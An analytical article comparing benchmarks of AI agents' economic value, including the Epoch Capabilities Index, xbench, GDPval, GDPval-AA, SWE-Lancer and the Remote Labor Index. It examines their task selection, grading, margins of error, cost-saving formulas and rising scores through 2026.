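The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, already uses a similar method on a large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach behind it. The formula is the same as xbench's, but it is applied to a whole benchmark instead of a single task, so it predicts a model's average score on that benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and slope.

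Their table had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the cells were empty. They could still link the benchmarks because many models had scores on several of them, and they dropped any model with three scores or fewer. The index has since grown to 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, but not xbench.

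To keep each model and benchmark fixed, Epoch AI treats versions of GPT-4o released on different days as separate models and lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, as separate benchmarks. An agent product that changes without a new name or version number would not fit into this system.

The index also needs a zero point and a unit, which the formula doesn't supply. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI's *Methodology* now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, this makes the numbers readable, but shared models still link the benchmarks.

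An example on the same page shows the slope's effect correctly. It compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. For a model's expected score to rise from 20% to 80%, its ECI has to increase by about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Unlike xbench, the ECI comes with margins of error. Epoch AI puts the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with a 90% interval from 142.6 to 147.3, and o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The intervals overlap, so o3's lead is uncertain.

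Ho and colleagues also checked their estimates against the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and kept the rest for validation. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length.

The ECI has weaknesses that an xbench index would share. Many of the scores it uses come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that developers may publish only their best results, and that a model's ECI can shift when other models get new results. It also describes absolute ECI values as meaningless by themselves. Comparing them can show that one model is more capable than another, but not what its work is worth. Ho and colleagues note that the capability score also leaves out speed and price.

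A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that used images. In xbench's May 2025 results, Grok3-Search came third in marketing but ninth in recruitment. A recruiter would learn little from an average of the two, so xbench would need a separate index for each profession, each based on fewer tasks.

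### How precise a single round is

Comparing agents within one round avoids most of these problems. Chen and colleagues tested all the products within about a month and noticed no major updates in that time. But each product's web interface came with its own search system and tools. The results may help a customer choose between products, but they don't show whether one scored higher because of a better model or a better search tool.

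The small number of tasks adds a large error. If a test is pass or fail and an agent passes 30 of 50 tasks, the standard error of its 60% pass rate is:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.069

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 46% to 74%.

xbench's marks have five levels, which makes the error somewhat smaller. Chen and colleagues don't publish how widely the marks varied between tasks. If we assume a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin on an agent's average is about 8 points either way. The agents all attempted the same tasks, which cancels out some of the luck when we compare two of them. With a correlation of 0.5 between their marks, the margin on the difference is also about 8 points.

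On these assumptions, o3's 14-point lead in recruitment is too large to be luck, but luck could explain the 7-point gap between second and seventh place. In marketing, o3 led by 3 points, which would be within the margin of error even if the standard deviation were 20. HSG would need nearly 400 tasks to establish a 3-point lead if the standard deviation were 30. Comparing agents from two rounds through a shared agent combines the errors of both rounds, which raises the margin from 8 points to about 12.

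These margins are calculated as if the 50 cases were a random sample of headhunting work, but the cases came from the firms that agreed to help. The margins also leave out errors by the judge. *AgentIF-OneDay* reports that Gemini-3-Pro-preview agreed with people on 80.1% of the criteria, Gemini-2.5-Pro on 73.9% and GPT-5.1 on 63.8%. A later round with a different judge might therefore give different scores for the same work, and comparisons between rounds have to account for this unless the new judge also re-marks the old answers.

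An agent's results also vary from one attempt to the next. On ScienceQA, xbench's test of graduate-level science, *xbench evals* gives o3-high a score of 60.8, but the model solved 78% of the questions at least once in five attempts. HSG could measure this variation on its recruitment tasks by running each of the 50 several times, but that would not make the tasks more representative.

### What xbench has released since 2025

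HSG said it would refresh the DeepSearch questions every quarter. xbench published DeepSearch-2510, with 100 new questions, in October 2025. *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, still used that version a year later. Keeping the same questions for a year makes scores easier to compare but gives the questions more time to leak.

The xbench team's larger new release was AgentIF-OneDay, with 104 everyday tasks such as planning a conference trip or choosing the cheapest phone contract. About 60% involve work, and the rest involve study or personal life. Each task's rubric adds points for meeting requirements and subtracts them for serious mistakes, with a minimum score of 0. For example, an agent that earns 8 out of 10 points and loses 3 for mistakes scores 0.5.

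The team tested four products in December 2025:

| Agent | Score |
|---|---|
| Manus | 0.645 |
| Genspark | 0.635 |
| ChatGPT-Agent | 0.626 |
| Minimax-Agent | 0.562 |

*AgentIF-OneDay* offers only thin evidence for its conclusion that companies building on other developers' models have caught up with those that train their own agents. With a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks and a correlation of 0.5 between agents, the margin of error on the difference between the scores of Manus and ChatGPT-Agent is about 0.06. Manus, which HSG has funded, could be anywhere from 0.08 ahead to 0.04 behind.

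AgentIF-OneDay should be easier to repeat than the recruitment and marketing tests. In the tasks it generated with AI, the team replaced phrases such as "last week" with fixed dates and checked that the sources existed. *OneDayAgent*, a paper by other researchers published in August 2026, compares a newer agent with xbench's official results from December 2025. Some tasks still involve searching the web, so part of any difference in scores may come from changes in what the agents could find.

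Neither release continues the professional track. A March 2026 copy of *xbench evals* lists no second round of recruitment or marketing results and no IRT scores. In June 2026, xbench's public datasets were AgentIF-OneDay, ScienceQA and the two DeepSearch sets. HSG may have run further professional tests in private, but the only public recruitment and marketing scores are from May 2025, so outsiders can't measure progress since then.

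## GDPval: tasks from the occupations with the largest wage bills

HSG picked recruitment and marketing for xbench because it thought there would soon be a market for agents in those fields. OpenAI chose the occupations for GDPval, released in September 2025, using official statistics on what the US economy produces and what its workers earn. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations. OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation, and used that subset for its 2025 results.

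### From GDP to 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each produced more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, healthcare, finance, retail, wholesale and information. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in that occupation, so no occupation could appear twice.

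The researchers next removed occupations that aren't mostly digital. O*NET rates the tasks in each occupation for importance, frequency and relevance. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each task as digital or not, and they weighted the task by the average of its three ratings, each divided by its maximum. For example, a task with 4 out of 5 for importance, 3.5 out of 7 for frequency and 80 out of 100 for relevance has a weight of 0.7. An occupation counts as digital if its digital tasks carry at least 60% of the total weight. If an occupation has three tasks with weights of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, and only the first two are digital, its digital share is 70% and it qualifies.

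GDPval then selected the five digital occupations in each sector with the largest total pay, which is roughly the number of workers multiplied by their average salary. The total is 44 occupations, so one of the nine sectors must have only four. This ranking can put a large, modestly paid occupation above a small, well-paid one. For example, a million clerks on $45,000 would earn $45 billion in total, more than the $30 billion earned by 200,000 lawyers on $150,000.

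Unlike xbench, OpenAI didn't select for work that AI can already do or that is easy to score. That makes GDPval a better guide to how much of the work in these occupations AI can do, but it also meant that OpenAI needed people to mark the results.

### What the $3 trillion refers to

People in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, but the tasks in GDPval are worth far less. Patwardhan and colleagues priced each task at replacement cost, using the occupation's median hourly wage. The mean price is $391, so all 1,320 tasks together are worth about $517,000. The median price is $147. The most expensive task, at $32,029, makes up about 6% of the total.

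A small sample can still represent the whole, but the evidence that GDPval's does is mixed. Its 220 public tasks involve 208 of the 1,470 tasks (14%) that O*NET lists for these occupations, or about five of the 33 listed for a typical occupation. Coverage is much higher in broader categories, with the same 220 tasks involving 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities and 25 of its 35 skills. When OpenAI describes GDPval as covering the majority of work activities, it is using one of these broader categories.

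The $3 trillion also includes pay for non-digital work, which GDPval doesn't test and which can account for up to 40% of an occupation's weighted tasks. For example, the total includes a nurse's whole salary, including pay for the hours spent with patients.

### How professionals wrote the tasks

The experts who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and the BBC. Each expert based the request, the files and the finished deliverable on their own work.

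Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces a task for an audio technician working with a touring band. The band's managers need a one-page stage plan to send to each venue. The request describes five musicians, including a drummer who sings and needs a loudspeaker at about the ten o'clock position, and a bass player who also plays accordion and acoustic guitar. The agent has to draw every amplifier, microphone and loudspeaker in the right place, list the inputs and outputs at the top, and number the loudspeakers anticlockwise from stage right. A venue's crew would notice at once if the plan put the drummer's loudspeaker on the wrong side. They might also care whether they can read the plan quickly, but that is harder to put into a rubric.

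OpenAI's models screened each draft task for problems such as missing files or work that would take only five minutes. The experts could ignore this advice. At least three people then reviewed the task: a generalist, someone from the occupation, and a final reviewer who worked with the task's writer until it was good enough. The experts rated the full set 4.4 out of 5 on average for how well the tasks represented their occupation. This rating is useful evidence that the tasks are realistic, but it isn't an outside opinion, because most of the reviewers came from the same pool as the task writers.

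### Blind comparisons with an expert's work

To grade the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues hired additional experts from each occupation. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The team ran each model three times on each task, and three graders judged each result, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

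The graders may sometimes have guessed which deliverable came from a model. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The team removed model names from the files but didn't change the style, since style is part of what a client receives.

The 71% agreement between human graders includes partial credit. A preference for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, and agreement is 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. If one grader prefers the model's stage plan and another calls a tie, their agreement is 50%. Graders who tossed a coin to choose between the two deliverables would also average 50%, so 71% is modest. A single verdict is weak evidence about a single deliverable, but averaging many verdicts makes a model's overall score much steadier.

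OpenAI's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often when it judged the work of OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own output. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that needed the internet or a programming language other than Python. OpenAI offers it as a cheaper substitute but still recommends human graders.

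### From 47.6% to 84.9%

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with the experts. It was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. With only 220 tasks, the margin of error on such a score could be up to seven percentage points. The scores for individual occupations are far less reliable because each is based on only five tasks.

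Scores then rose quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* compared this with 38.8% for GPT-5. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) gave these scores, again counting wins and ties:

| Model | Wins or ties |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
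| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

Because the score includes ties as well as wins, a model exactly as good as the experts scores more than 50%. If 20% of comparisons are ties, for example, it scores 60%. GPT-5.2 Thinking won about 50% of its comparisons and lost 29%, so its lead over the experts was smaller than its score of 70.9% suggests. Claude Opus 4.1 was further behind the experts than its score of 47.6% suggests.

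The scores also depend on the instructions and tools the model is given. GPT-5 originally left black squares in more than half of its PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to convert its documents to images and look at them before submitting. It then inspected its work in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. A company that uses the model without such a prompt may get worse work than the benchmark suggests.

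A score of 84.9% applies to well-specified tasks that an agent can finish alone at a computer. But agents have scored far lower on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index. GDPval could become saturated as scores approach 100%. Patwardhan and colleagues anticipated this and suggested that increasingly strong models could replace the human experts as the standard of comparison.

### GDPval-AA compares models with each other

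Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, compares models in this way in GDPval-AA, its own version of the benchmark. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model attempts the 220 public tasks with the same harness, Stirrup, which lets it search the web, run code and view images for up to 250 turns. An LLM judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task, with the models' identities hidden. The judge for each comparison is GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5.

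The results become Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess and estimates each player's strength from wins and losses against the others. The ratings need a fixed point, so Artificial Analysis sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In late November 2026 the highest ratings were:

| Model | Elo | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
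| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 9 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, and a lead of 266 points means winning about 82%. Claude Opus 5.5 is therefore well ahead of the DeepSeek model but level with the next two, given the margins of error. The judges come from three of the companies whose models they grade, which could bias the ratings. Even so, Meta's Muse Wonder Full and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro placed in the top three, although neither company has a judge on the panel.

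GDPval-AA gives every model the same tools and costs much less than hiring experts. But it leaves out the experts' deliverables, so a rating of 1866 doesn't show whether an agent's work is as good as a professional's. If every model improved by the same amount, the gaps between their ratings wouldn't change.

Ratings from different versions can't be compared either. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1,890. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) listed the same model at 1,600.1 on the second version. *GPT-5.6* reported GDPval-AA instead of the percentage against experts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* included neither in its table of professional tests. Artificial Analysis has dropped GDPval-AA from its overall index of model intelligence.

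### How a 90-fold advantage becomes 1.12-fold

On average, an expert needs 404 minutes for one of the public tasks, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes and 76 cents, which makes it 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. Those figures leave out checking, so Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how long the work takes if an expert tries the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough:

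expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's time, R is the time for review, H is the expert's time to do the task, and w is the chance that the expert accepts the model's work. The average review took 109 minutes, and w for GPT-5 was 0.39. In minutes, this gives:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360

An expert takes 404 minutes per task without GPT-5 and an expected 360 minutes with it, which saves 44 minutes and makes the expert 1.12 times as fast. The expected cost per task falls from $361 to $307, a factor of 1.18.

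The model's speed hardly affects the gain, because redoing rejected work takes 246 of the 360 minutes and reviewing takes most of the rest. If GPT-5 answered instantly, the gain would rise only from 1.12 to 1.14.

Using the model saves time only if the work it spares the expert, w × H, is greater than the time spent on the attempt and the review, M + R. The break-even value of w is therefore:

(4.5 + 109) / 404 = 0.28

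Below 28%, the expert would finish sooner by ignoring the model. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

The gain also has a limit. If the expert accepts every result, w is 1 and only the attempt and the review remain, so the gain is 404 / 113.5, or about 3.6-fold. Even with a better model, the expert can't exceed that without reviewing faster or reviewing less. A tenfold gain would require finishing the attempt and the review in 40 minutes.

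Patwardhan and colleagues also considered an expert who keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is acceptable. With w at 0.39, this takes 2.6 attempts on average. At 113.5 minutes each, the total is 291 minutes, a gain of 1.39. Their results for four OpenAI models were:

| Model | w | Speed without review | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
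| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

The last column is probably too favourable to the better models, because it is calculated as if every attempt had the same chance of success. If GPT-5 could always do 39% of the tasks and never do the others, a second attempt at a failed task would also fail, and reviewing it would be a waste.

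Later models do better. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as an expert, which implies at most 37 minutes per task. Using its score of 70.9% as w gives an expected time of about 263 minutes and a gain of 1.53. If GPT-5.5 also took 37 minutes, its score of 84.9% would give a gain of almost 2. Both estimates use the 2025 review time, but experts may need more or less time to check newer models' work.

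### Whether ties count as acceptable

Patwardhan and colleagues define w as the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's deliverable better than the human's, but w almost certainly includes ties too. The 39.0% they use for GPT-5 is almost the same as the 38.8% that CoinGeek reported for GPT-5's wins and ties combined.

Including ties makes sense, since an expert has no reason to redo work that is as good as their own, but it affects the result considerably. The break-even point is 28%, so if ties made up more than 11 of GPT-5's 39 percentage points, counting only wins would show no time saved. For GPT-5.2, counting only the 50% of comparisons that it won outright reduces the gain from 1.53 to 1.16.

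One could also argue for a higher w, because work can lose to an expert's version and still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". In about 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% that were "catastrophic".

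Bad and catastrophic work made up 29% of the 61% of deliverables that lost, or about 18% of all deliverables. If the expert redoes only that work, the expected time falls to 185 minutes and the gain rises from 1.12 to about 2.2. The estimate therefore depends on the employer's standards as well as on the model. Acceptable work may be enough for an internal summary, but a law firm that charges for the best work would have to redo more.

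### Whether the formula is too harsh on the model

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their calculation of repeated attempts penalises the model too heavily. They reasonably point out that, in practice, an expert who sees a mistake can correct the prompt, which makes the next attempt more likely to succeed, and that reviews become faster as the expert gets used to the task.

They also point out that the formula includes no time for reviewing the human's work, although a supervisor would often check it. If the expert's work also needed a 109-minute review, the task would take 513 minutes without the model and 426 with it, and the gain would be 1.20 instead of 1.12. The formula also assumes that the expert starts from scratch after a failed attempt, though a flawed draft may contain useful parts.

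Other simplifications favour the model. GPT-5's 1.12 comes from multiplying the average failure rate by the average task length, but models win less often on longer tasks. If w is 60% on a 100-minute task and 20% on a 700-minute task, the averages (40% and 400 minutes) give the expert an expected 240 minutes of redoing per task. The correct figure is 300 minutes, the average of 40 for the first task and 560 for the second.

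The graders could also compare the model's deliverable with a finished human version, which makes omissions easier to notice. An expert at work wouldn't have that version, and might take longer to review the deliverable or accept one that should have failed.

The length of the tasks is also uncertain, because the experts reported their own times, which colleagues then checked. The cost analysis uses an average of 404 minutes for the public tasks, but the paper's summary table lists 9.49 hours, or 569 minutes. With the longer time, GPT-5's gain would be 1.24 and the break-even point would fall to 20%. Some of these corrections raise the gain and others lower it, so 1.12 is best treated as a rough estimate for a model that experts could use in 2025.

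### What happens when the request leaves things out

Like the credit memo task, GDPval's tasks include their context, and expert graders rated 89% of the public ones as well specified. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* noted that models did well when given the brief, data and formatting requirements, and less well in occupations that depend on understanding what a client really wants.

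Patwardhan and colleagues tested this by shortening the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and what format to use. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test used an earlier version of the public tasks, so its scores aren't comparable with the main results.

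Part of the decline may have little to do with AI. The human deliverables came from experts who knew the background to their own tasks, and another professional given the shorter request might also have done worse. A fairer test would give the same short request to a professional who was new to the task. It would also let both the human and the model ask questions, which GDPval doesn't allow.

The cost formula leaves out the time it takes to write a request with all the necessary context. GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so an expert who needs an extra 44 minutes to explain the task in writing saves no time. For a weekly task, the expert could reuse most of the request and keep more of the saving.

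The first version of GDPval also excludes work that needs a lot of unwritten knowledge, access to personal information, specialised company software or communication with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge these limits and plan to add more interactive tasks. They also describe 30 tasks per occupation as a limited first sample.

### The cost of catastrophic mistakes

One serious mistake can wipe out an average saving of $54 per task. Patwardhan and colleagues used "catastrophic" for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. Their formula treats these failures the same as a poorly formatted slide, with the expert noticing the problem and redoing the task. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

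About 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables were catastrophic, which is roughly 1.8% of all its deliverables. Suppose a company uses GPT-5's work without review and saves the full $360 per task. If experts never made catastrophic mistakes and GPT-5's other failures were harmless, the company would lose money once the average catastrophe cost more than about $20,000. A wrong diagnosis could easily cost more than that, while an insulting email to a customer usually wouldn't.

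Review reduces the risk but also removes most of the saving. If reviewers miss one catastrophic mistake in ten, about 0.18% of tasks still end in a catastrophic mistake. With only $54 saved per task, the company loses money once the average catastrophic mistake costs more than about $30,000, compared with $20,000 without review. A proper comparison would also need to include how often human experts make catastrophic mistakes, which OpenAI's severity test didn't measure.

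## SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index: work with a freelance price

GDPval's prices depend on an estimate of working time and a choice of wage. Freelance work already has a price agreed by the client and the freelancer, which can reflect things a standard wage doesn't, such as how difficult the job is and how badly the client needs it. Freelance jobs also tend to be self-contained. Scale AI, which helped build the Remote Labor Index, chose them because they come with a clear brief, price and deliverable, and it expected them to give the clearest view of what agents can do on their own.

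The price paid for a project depends on the market. The average project in the Remote Labor Index cost $632.60 and took 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour, which reflects what freelancers on an international website charge. GDPval's public tasks work out at about $54 an hour, which reflects what American employees earn. At GDPval's rate, the index's 6,000 hours of work would cost more than $320,000 instead of $143,991.

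### SWE-Lancer's million dollars

OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February 2025, seven months before GDPval. It contains over 1,400 software jobs from the freelancing website Upwork, with payouts totaling $1 million. In the coding tasks, a model fixes a bug or adds a feature. In the management tasks, it reads competing proposals for a job and succeeds if it picks the one the job's original manager chose.

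The coding tasks use end-to-end tests, which operate the finished application as a customer would, for example by logging in and submitting a form. A model that gets one function right still fails if the form doesn't work. According to DX, a company that measures software developers' productivity, each test was verified three times.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks and 44.9% of the management tasks. Analytics Vidhya's *OpenAI's SWE-Lancer Benchmark* (2025) reports that the tasks it solved in a subset called SWE-Lancer Diamond were worth $208,050 of a possible $500,800. The Decoder puts the figure for the full set at over $400,000.

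The management tasks make these earnings look more impressive than the coding results alone would. A model that guesses among four proposals will be right a quarter of the time, whereas random code passes no tests. eWeek reported that in the coding tasks, the models were better at fixing bugs than at understanding the root problem.

These results are outdated because programming agents have since improved a lot. Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking arm, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a different set of long programming tasks.

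*Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025) imitates SWE-Lancer but lacks its main advantage, which is that its prices were real. The paper introduces over 1,100 freelance-style programming tasks that a computer can mark automatically, with estimated prices averaging about $306. The stated total is roughly $1.6 million, although 1,100 tasks at $306 come to only about $340,000.

### Projects bought from 358 freelancers

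The Remote Labor Index, released in October 2025, extended the idea from programming to work such as animation, architecture and music. Mazeika and colleagues advertised on Upwork for freelancers in 43 categories and offered to buy samples of their past projects. They recruited 358 people, who had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs, and paid them between $15 and $200 per sample. Each sample included the brief, the client's files and the finished deliverable.

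The team collected 550 projects this way and kept 207 after checking that each was complete and clear without further explanation. They added seven projects in less common kinds of work and 33 whose creators they had found online. These total 247, so seven must have been removed before the final count of 240.

For one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making five short animations of a new pair of earbuds. Brand and Burnham describe another project, in which arranging "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments took 30 hours. They suggest multimedia work takes so long because it involves many fiddly details.

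Clients paid for most of the projects, but some of the prices are estimates. Mazeika and colleagues accepted either the amount a freelancer had earned for the work or the freelancer's estimate of a fair price for redoing it from scratch. Freelancers reported all of these amounts themselves, and if they gave a range, the team used the midpoint. Price and working time have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales, which is some evidence that the reports are reasonable. About 5% of the projects have no price, so completing one adds nothing to an agent's earnings.

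A few large projects also dominate the total. The most expensive cost $22,500, almost 16% of the $143,991. An agent that completed only that project would have earned 13 times as much as the best agent did at release.

### Work the index leaves out

Upwork divides its jobs into 64 categories, and the final index covers 23 of them. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, teamwork and work that involves talking to the client, such as tutoring. They also left out search engine optimisation, because a client has to wait to see whether a website rises in the rankings. Evaluators view every deliverable in a web browser, which ruled out back-end development (the part of a website that users don't see) and desktop applications.

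Most of these exclusions probably make the index easier than freelance work as a whole. A freelancer often has to work out what the client wants, send a draft and deal with complaints, while an agent in the index receives a complete brief and submits once.

Mazeika and colleagues also made the index harder by excluding content writing and related categories. They did so because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would reveal little about progress. This is sensible for a test meant to last, but it makes the score underestimate how much freelance work AI can do. Suppose writing makes up 10% of the market and an agent can do all of it, along with 2.5% of everything else. The agent can then do about 12% of the work, but it would score 2.5% on an index that excludes writing.

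### Whether a reasonable client would accept the work

Evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The agent's work meets the standard for a 2 and is better overall.

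Three people judge each project and the majority decides. A rating of 2 or 3 counts as a success. The evaluators must judge as a client would, not by personal taste, and overlook minor flaws like those in the freelancer's version. They may stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. The average evaluation took 11.4 minutes.

This standard is stricter than a client's decision to buy. A client might choose an adequate $5 logo over a better $200 one, but the index would count the $5 logo as a failure if it satisfied the brief less well.

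Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% on GDPval. The higher figure isn't evidence of better judgment, because when nearly every project fails, evaluators agree often even if they judge badly. Two people who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time.

The team's own checks are better evidence. They reviewed every success and removed the mistaken ones. Two team members also re-examined a random sample of 50 projects and found none in which the evaluators had wrongly preferred the human's work. With a sample that small, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best agent's score at release.

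### Three measures on one small bundle

Mazeika and colleagues turn the verdicts into three measures of how much work an agent can take over. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's. "Dollars earned" is the total human price of those projects. "Autoflation", a blend of "automation" and "deflation", is the percentage by which the cost of the whole bundle falls if the buyer uses the cheapest successful method for each project:

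autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest successful costs) / (sum of the human costs)

If no agent succeeds at a project, the human price stays in the sum.

Suppose a bundle contains three projects priced at $1,000, $200 and $100, and an agent completes only the $200 one, at a cost of $5:

- The automation rate is 1/3, or 33%.
- The agent earns $200, about 15% of the $1,300 available.
- The bundle now costs $1,000 + $5 + $100 = $1,105, so autoflation is 1 − 1,105/1,300, or 15%.

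If the agent had completed only the $1,000 project, at a cost of $5, the automation rate would still be 33%, but its earnings would rise to $1,000 and autoflation to 77%.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* defines another measure, "cost savings", which averages the percentage saved on each project. In the first example, the savings are 0%, 97.5% and 0%, so the average is 32.5%, more than double the autoflation figure. Averaging percentages gives a $100 project as much weight as a $1,000 one, so autoflation better reflects what a buyer of the whole bundle would save.

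### What autoflation leaves out

The 15% saving includes the $5 for the successful attempt but nothing for the two failures. A buyer who didn't know which project the agent could do would have to try all three, and would then have to check the results. The table shows how the saving changes if each check costs $10:

| What the buyer pays for | Total cost of using the agent | Saving on the bundle |
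|---|---|---|
| The successful attempt only | $5 | 15.0% |
| Three attempts at $5 | $15 | 14.2% |
| Three attempts at $5, with checks | $45 | 11.9% |
| Three attempts at $50, with checks | $180 | 1.5% |
| Three attempts at $150, with checks | $480 | −21.5% |

Failures hardly matter when an attempt costs $5, but at $150 the buyer would have done better to hire freelancers for everything.

Autoflation also assumes that the buyer already knows which agent to use for each project. Suppose a second agent completes only the $100 project, for $4. The formula combines the two successes and gives autoflation of 22.4%. A buyer without that knowledge would have to run both agents on all three projects and check six deliverables, which would reduce the saving to 16.4%. Real buyers would fall in between, because they would learn from experience which agent to use for logos and which jobs not to give to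 agents.

In the first results, Manus, the best agent, earned $1,720 from 240 projects, or $7.17 per attempt. Generating a deliverable cost $2.34 on average across the agents, which leaves $4.83 for checking it. If the check took the evaluators' average of 11.4 minutes, a client whose time was worth more than about $25 an hour would have lost money by trying Manus on every project. A client would also have to check a freelancer's work, but wouldn't have to check about 40 deliverables to find one worth keeping.

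The calculation also holds human prices fixed, although freelancers might charge less once agents could do the same work.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

Mazeika and colleagues published results for six agents in October 2025. The percentages correspond to these numbers of projects out of 240:

| Agent | Projects completed | Automation rate | Dollars earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 |
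| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 |

The agents completed so few projects that their ranking means little. GPT-5 completed one project fewer than Grok 4 but earned $322 more. The projects Manus completed were worth about $287 each, less than half the average project price, so it earned only 1.2% of the money available.

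Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did better with sound effects, advertising images, written reports and interactive charts. Manus, for example, made two acceptable Halloween advertisements for a recipe company.

The best score has since risen quickly:

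| Reported | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| By November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The newest score, equivalent to 99 of the 240 projects, comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes it from Anthropic's published comparisons. Scale Labs lists GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, one project behind Claude Opus 5.5. Scores near 21% have a margin of error of about five points either way, so those two are effectively level, but Claude Fable 5.2 is well ahead of both. Hinchcliffe puts the historical doubling time at roughly three months. That pace can't last long, since two more doublings would take the newest score past 100%.

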